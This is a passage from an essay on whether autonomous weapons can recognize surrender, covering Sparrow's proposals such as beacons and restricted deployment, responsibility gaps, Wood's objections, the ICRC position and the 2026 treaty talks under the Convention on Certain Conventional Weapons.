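States could also make surrender easier for machines to detect. Sparrow imagines every military unit carrying an electronic beacon that sends an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry one, and it would also help them surrender to humans. He finds it harder to believe that every infantry unit in the world would have a beacon, and wildly implausible that insurgents would.

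The beacon would also have to replace the older signals. If raised hands still protected a soldier, an autonomous weapon would still have to recognize them, and the beacon would only give some people another way to surrender. To remove that requirement, states would have to agree that anyone who has not switched on a beacon remains a legitimate target. A soldier whose beacon was lost or broken would then have no way to surrender to the machine, even if he stood in the open with his hands up.

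Sparrow considers it debatable whether such a rule would be acceptable. It seems to conflict with the ban on denying quarter. But no rule can ensure that every attempt to surrender succeeds, so one might argue that designers who build a machine to detect beacons have done enough. This argument is less convincing for a soldier without a beacon. Human troops may miss his raised hands by accident, but under this rule the machine's designers would have decided in advance that they should not count.

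Later proposals for signals that machines can read have dealt mainly with medical units and other protected people and places. Hinck and colleagues suggested a protective emblem that different kinds of sensor could detect, using means such as radar beacons. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* describes a shared digital network for reporting what is protected. Such signals suit hospitals better than surrendering soldiers, because a hospital can install a transmitter before fighting starts, while a soldier may decide to surrender in seconds and have only his hands to signal with. Sparrow similarly suggests that ships that become hospital ships could reasonably be expected to broadcast the change. Encryption might prove that a beacon is genuine, but not that its user means to stop fighting.

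### Choosing where to use it

Sparrow thinks the most promising workaround is to use autonomous weapons only in kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to recognize. Aircraft fighting one another have no widely agreed way to surrender. The crew of a tank usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine's crew can announce their surrender by underwater telephone, or surface, fly a white flag and come out on deck. Warships use flags and lights, which machines were already fairly good at reading in 2015. The American CAPTOR mine was in effect an early case of this approach, since it attacked only submerged submarines and was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered.

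These signals are large and standardized, so the machine has to interpret much less than it would with infantry in a city or a jungle. Sparrow admits that a tank crew could still fake surrender, and the restriction would keep autonomous weapons out of much of the fighting on land. He suggests that armies might combine several workarounds but does not work out how.

### Can anyone surrender to a machine?

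Even a weapon that recognized surrender perfectly might have no way to take prisoners. Sparrow reports the military ethicist Stephen Coleman's view that nobody can surrender unless a unit is present that can accept the surrender and take effective control. If so, surrendering to an autonomous weapon would probably be impossible, and the weapon would not need to recognize any attempt. Sparrow rejects this excuse because, if nobody could surrender to such weapons, using them would arguably be unethical in a wide range of roles.

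Lawyers have long had a similar dispute about aircraft, and some hold that surrendering to an aircraft never has legal effect. American Apache pilots in Iraq received legal advice that people "cannot surrender to aircraft", and then killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. The more common view is that the legal effect depends on the circumstances. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach at American military institutions, defend that view in Articles of War and apply it to Ukraine's drones.

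Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte compare the drone's operator to a lone infantryman whose unit sends him to meet a group of Russians and walk them back. Most people would agree that the Russians have surrendered once they follow his directions, and the operator gives the same directions from further away. The drone need not be armed, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic. They add that, under the US military's manual, an army may not refuse a surrender because guarding the prisoners would be inconvenient.

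Their argument relies on the human operator, who checks that the soldier's hands are up, acknowledges him and leads him away. An autonomous drone might eventually do all this. A drone that blows itself up on its target could only turn aside, leaving the soldier in nobody's custody. On the strict view, he would still be a legitimate target. But Article 41 protects soldiers who have surrendered and are not yet in custody, which supports Sparrow.

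A soldier is still in danger after one machine has spared him. The officer who spoke to NV said that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering. Other Ukrainian units might also attack the soldier, and Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask how a drone's operator would tell those units that he was protected. An autonomous weapon would also need a way to tell them, or the next weapon to find him might treat him as a new target.

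## Whether it is right to use weapons that cannot recognize surrender

Each workaround either fails to remove the problem or keeps autonomous weapons out of much of the fighting. Armies may therefore have to decide whether to use a weapon they know will miss some surrenders. Sparrow thinks whether its use is right depends largely on what can happen between the weapon's release and its impact.

### The tight leash

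Sparrow's example of a weapon on a tight leash is a torpedo. Suppose a submarine captain watching an enemy warship sees no sign of surrender and fires a homing torpedo that he cannot recall. Unclassified sources suggest that the American Mk 48 ADCAP torpedo may run for as long as forty minutes towards a target at maximum range, so the warship could in theory surrender before the torpedo arrived. Sparrow writes that sinking it would then be "a tragedy, but not a war crime". The ship was a legitimate target when the captain fired, and Sparrow sees no ethical problem in the torpedo's inability to recognize surrender.

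Sparrow argues that the same could be true of an autonomous weapon that is fast or close to its target and that chooses among a few targets its user is already watching. The user checks for surrender just before release, so the weapon does not have to.

Forty minutes is a long time for a weapon that is meant to be tightly constrained. The torpedo seems acceptable mainly because someone has looked at this particular ship and has no reason to expect it to surrender within the hour. A drone that took forty minutes to reach a surrounded platoon with no ammunition left would be harder to defend, because its user could foresee that the platoon might have surrendered by then. If the captain could stop the torpedo and saw the ship surrender, he would have to stop it.

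### The long leash

Militaries want autonomous weapons in large part because they can wait for a long time and attack targets that nobody had singled out when they were launched. Sparrow's example is an unmanned submarine sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area. The idea was plausible in 2015, since the US Office of Naval Research had announced its interest in giving a large undersea drone the ability to hunt submarines. Whoever releases such a weapon has little idea whether any particular ship has surrendered or is about to.

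Sparrow gives no figures, but invented ones show how the risk grows when a weapon is on a longer leash. Suppose that a weapon on a tight leash cannot recognize surrender and attacks one target, which has a 0.1% chance of surrendering before impact. Its user can expect one wrongful attack per thousand launches. Now suppose that a weapon on a long leash meets 50 enemy units, each with a 4% chance of having surrendered. The weapon misses 20% of surrenders and attacks every unit that it does not recognize as having surrendered. On average, two of the 50 units have surrendered, and the weapon makes 0.4 wrongful attacks per launch. If the units surrender independently, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.2)^50, or about 33%.

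The second launch is 400 times as dangerous to people who surrender, even though the weapon recognizes most surrenders. But it also does far more fighting. A fairer comparison is with 50 tight-leash weapons fired at 50 ships, which would make an expected 0.05 wrongful attacks in total. The second launch is eight times as dangerous as that. To be no more dangerous than the 50 tight-leash weapons, the long-leash weapon would have to miss no more than 2.5% of surrenders.

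Real surrenders tend to come in clusters, as when a whole force gives up at once. The average would still be 0.4, but fewer launches would go wrong and each failure would be worse. Sparrow also points out that the danger does not keep growing in proportion to time, because captors eventually remove surrendered people from the battlefield.

On a view Sparrow associates with the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, the two leashes differ only in degree, and the person who authorizes the launch is responsible in both cases. That person may launch if the chance of hitting a surrendered unit is below some reasonable threshold, given the weapon's role, its targeting criteria, where it will operate and how often it fails to recognize a surrender. Sparrow does not specify the threshold, and he offers two objections to this approach.

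### Are precautions owed to each person?

The law requires attackers to take precautions, and an army might claim it did so by calculating that its weapon was unlikely to hit anyone who had surrendered. Sparrow replies that the duty may be owed to the particular person whose life is at stake. When a weapon operates without close human supervision, no human has assessed whether the crew it is attacking has surrendered, and the machine cannot reliably do so. Telling the crew that the weapon rarely attacks people who have surrendered does not answer their complaint that nobody checked. Sparrow leaves open whether the duty to take precautions is in fact owed to each person in this way.

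If armies owed every person an individual check, laying an antitank mine would breach that duty, because the army never assesses the crew who eventually drive over it. Yet the law permits antitank mines, as well as tethered naval mines that detect passing ships. Critics of autonomous weapons can point instead to the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which prohibits antipersonnel mines, and a Hague Convention of 1907, which prohibits free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. Sparrow thinks the comparison with mines is unlikely to settle the question.

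The comparison with mines doesn't help either side much. States banned antipersonnel mines because they kill whoever sets them off, including civilians, not because they fail to recognize surrender. But the mines that remain legal are a poor precedent for the undersea hunter. A tank crew who have surrendered and stopped driving are in little danger from a mine, whereas the hunter searches for ships. The one-hour rule may be the most useful part of the comparison, because it makes a mine safer by limiting how long it stays dangerous, without requiring it to recognize anything.

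A more modest version of Sparrow's objection still holds. An army that could easily have shortened the patrol, kept a communications link open or fitted better sensors, but didn't, failed to take every reasonable precaution, however low the average risk. An acceptable average is therefore not enough on its own, although the army need not check every crew separately.

### Does it deny quarter?

Sparrow's other objection is that deploying such a weapon may amount to denying quarter. Some people who want to surrender will have no real opportunity to do so, because the machine will not recognize the attempt, and whoever deployed it knew this or should have known. That person may still wish the machine were better at recognizing surrender. So the objection works only if the rule against denying quarter requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender, and does not just forbid them to take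 it away on purpose.

The narrower reading fits the rule that armies need not invite a surrender before attacking, though they must still respect one they should have recognized. How often the weapon recognizes surrender also matters. In the invented example, it spares four out of five units that surrender, so it would be odd to accuse its user of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The charge would be much more plausible against a weapon that missed every surrender and kept attacking infantry until nobody was left.

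Sparrow adds that anyone who thinks it impossible to surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners should conclude that long-leash use is prohibited.

Sparrow ends up "conflicted". If the risk is low enough, he thinks it may be ethical for someone to launch the weapon and accept responsibility for what it does. But launching a weapon that might strike months later, whether or not its target has surrendered, still seems wrong to him. A delay of months is an extreme case, since the war might be over by then, and the intuition is weaker for a patrol of a few hours.

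### Weapon or platform?

Accepting responsibility is hard because it is unclear what the person who launches the machine has done. Sparrow presents this as a dilemma about whether an autonomous weapon system is a weapon, like a torpedo, or a platform that uses weapons, like a warship.

If the machine is a weapon, launching it is an attack. Sparrow thinks it is most natural to say that the user attacks the whole target set, which is every unit the machine might strike under its criteria, including units that wander into the area later. On this reading, if one of those units has surrendered, the user has attacked people who surrendered. A bigger target set makes this more likely, however good the machine is at recognizing surrender. With the invented figures, the chance that at least one of the 50 units has surrendered is about 87%, compared with a 33% chance that the machine actually attacks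 a surrendered unit.

If the machine is a platform, it attacks its targets itself, and the user is not the attacker. But a machine cannot bear moral responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap: nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Critics usually treat this gap as an objection to autonomous weapons. Sparrow points out that people who want to use these weapons on a long leash need the gap, because otherwise the user is implicated whenever someone in the target set surrenders. Anyone who thinks a person must be responsible for every killing in war will find this reliance on the gap unacceptable.

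The choice also matters to campaigners for a ban. States have outlawed weapons as evil in themselves, but there is little precedent for outlawing a platform. It would also be hard to explain why an ordinary missile becomes an evil means of killing when a robot carries it.

The first half of the dilemma looks too strict, because it strangely implies that someone has attacked a crew even when his weapon recognized their surrender and left them alone. The March 2026 version of the ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, avoids this result. It treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. A crew the weapon does not engage has therefore not been attacked, while a human remains accountable for every strike. But the user must make sure in advance that every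 possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC says this is possible only under strict limits, so its view in effect requires those limits.

### Attacks, not weapons

Nathan Wood's objection in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more general than his reply about clear expressions of surrender. He argues that the principle of distinction applies to attacks rather than weapons. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law does not require it to. So limitations that restrict a weapon's use do not make it unlawful everywhere.

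Wood imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can bomb it, which would kill everyone, or send in a small armed drone that is good at recognizing uniforms but less good with guns. The drone will probably kill every soldier and three to five civilians, because it will mistake brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood says that using it does not breach distinction, since the attacker has directed it at the command centre, just as he would have directed the bomb. The law would even require him to use the drone, because it kills fewer civilians, unless he has an overriding military reason to keep it for later.

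On Wood's account, a machine only carries out a process that a person started. It never attacks anyone, so there is no responsibility gap. The user also escapes the other half of Sparrow's dilemma, because he attacks the command centre and not everyone the drone might shoot. The ICRC would disagree and count the shot at the man with the broom as a separate attack. Wood's solution also depends on having a target like the command centre. The user of the undersea hunter has chosen only an area and a type of target, and it is hard to say what he is attacking if not the ships that fit the description.

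The example also raises a problem about surrender. A bomb gives the soldiers in the building no time to surrender, but a drone that moves from room to room does, and Wood does not say that it can recognize raised hands. He concedes in a note that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be impermissible, because using it would mean fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. He says that all autonomous weapons will arguably need at least "minimal means" of recognizing people who are out of combat, or must be used in a way that spares such people by default, as with a single strike. Wood expects his drone to kill every soldier but does not guarantee it. Even so, using the drone seems to break his own rule unless it can recognize surrender.

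Wood is wrong to name Sparrow's paper among works that confuse objections to a weapon with objections to particular uses of it. Sparrow reaches different conclusions for different uses, such as attacks on submerged submarines and long-leash patrols, and he weighs factors close to those Wood tells commanders to consider. Wood has slightly more of a case against the part of the paper where Sparrow asks how reliable "a robot" must be, as though one standard might cover every use. But the two largely agree about surrender, and Wood's single strike is nearly the same as Sparrow's tight leash.

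### What governments are being asked to do

Human Rights Watch raised the problem before Sparrow's 2015 paper. Wood lists its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* among the works arguing that autonomous weapons could not recognize or respect surrender, and Sparrow cites the report when discussing civilians. Wood reports that Human Rights Watch called for a preemptive ban in 2016, arguing that the weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. In 2020 it set out elements for a treaty. Its claim about targets is much broader than Sparrow's claim about surrender, and Wood's objection fits it better.

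In a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued with editorial changes in March 2026, the ICRC calls for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that attack people directly, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Surrender is a large part of its case against weapons that attack people directly. The ICRC says that a soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands and one about to shoulder it may look similar in a machine's sensor data, and that a person can go from being a lawful target to being protected in seconds. It adds that using weapons that cannot recognize surrender or incapacity may deny quarter, especially if an army sends them out in swarms.

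The ICRC cites Sparrow twice in the 2026 version, once on the risk of misreading a surrender and once for an ethical view of denying quarter. Sparrow asks how likely a mistake is in a given role, but the ICRC goes further and finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also wants a ban soon for a practical reason. Armies have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, so states would have less to give up now than after using them against people had become common.

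The ban would not cover the undersea hunter, which attacks ships. The ICRC would limit such weapons to targets that are military by nature, restrict how long and how widely they operate, and require a human who can supervise them and switch them off. It would allow attacks on tanks and warships because these rarely stop being military objectives. As with Trabucco and Heller's similar proposal, this limit on targets does not protect a crew who surrender. The human supervisor and the limits on time and area would matter more to that crew than the choice of target.

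Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts specific weapons through separate protocols. On September 4, 2026, its expert group agreed on "a set of elements" for a possible instrument. By then, more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

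The experts' definition is close to the Pentagon's but refers to a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this could include a loose network in which a sensor finds the target, a second machine confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing during the fighting. Under a treaty with that wording, no one would need to decide whether the machine was a weapon or a platform, but it would be harder to say who or what was responsible for checking for a surrender.

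In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. Løvold took the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls (2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

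The treaty's members decide by consensus, however, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. Their review conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The seven countries' proposal failed. Stanciuc (2026) says in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States. Both countries want fewer limits on developing these weapons. The conference set no rule on surrender, and ABC News' account mentions neither surrender nor Sparrow.
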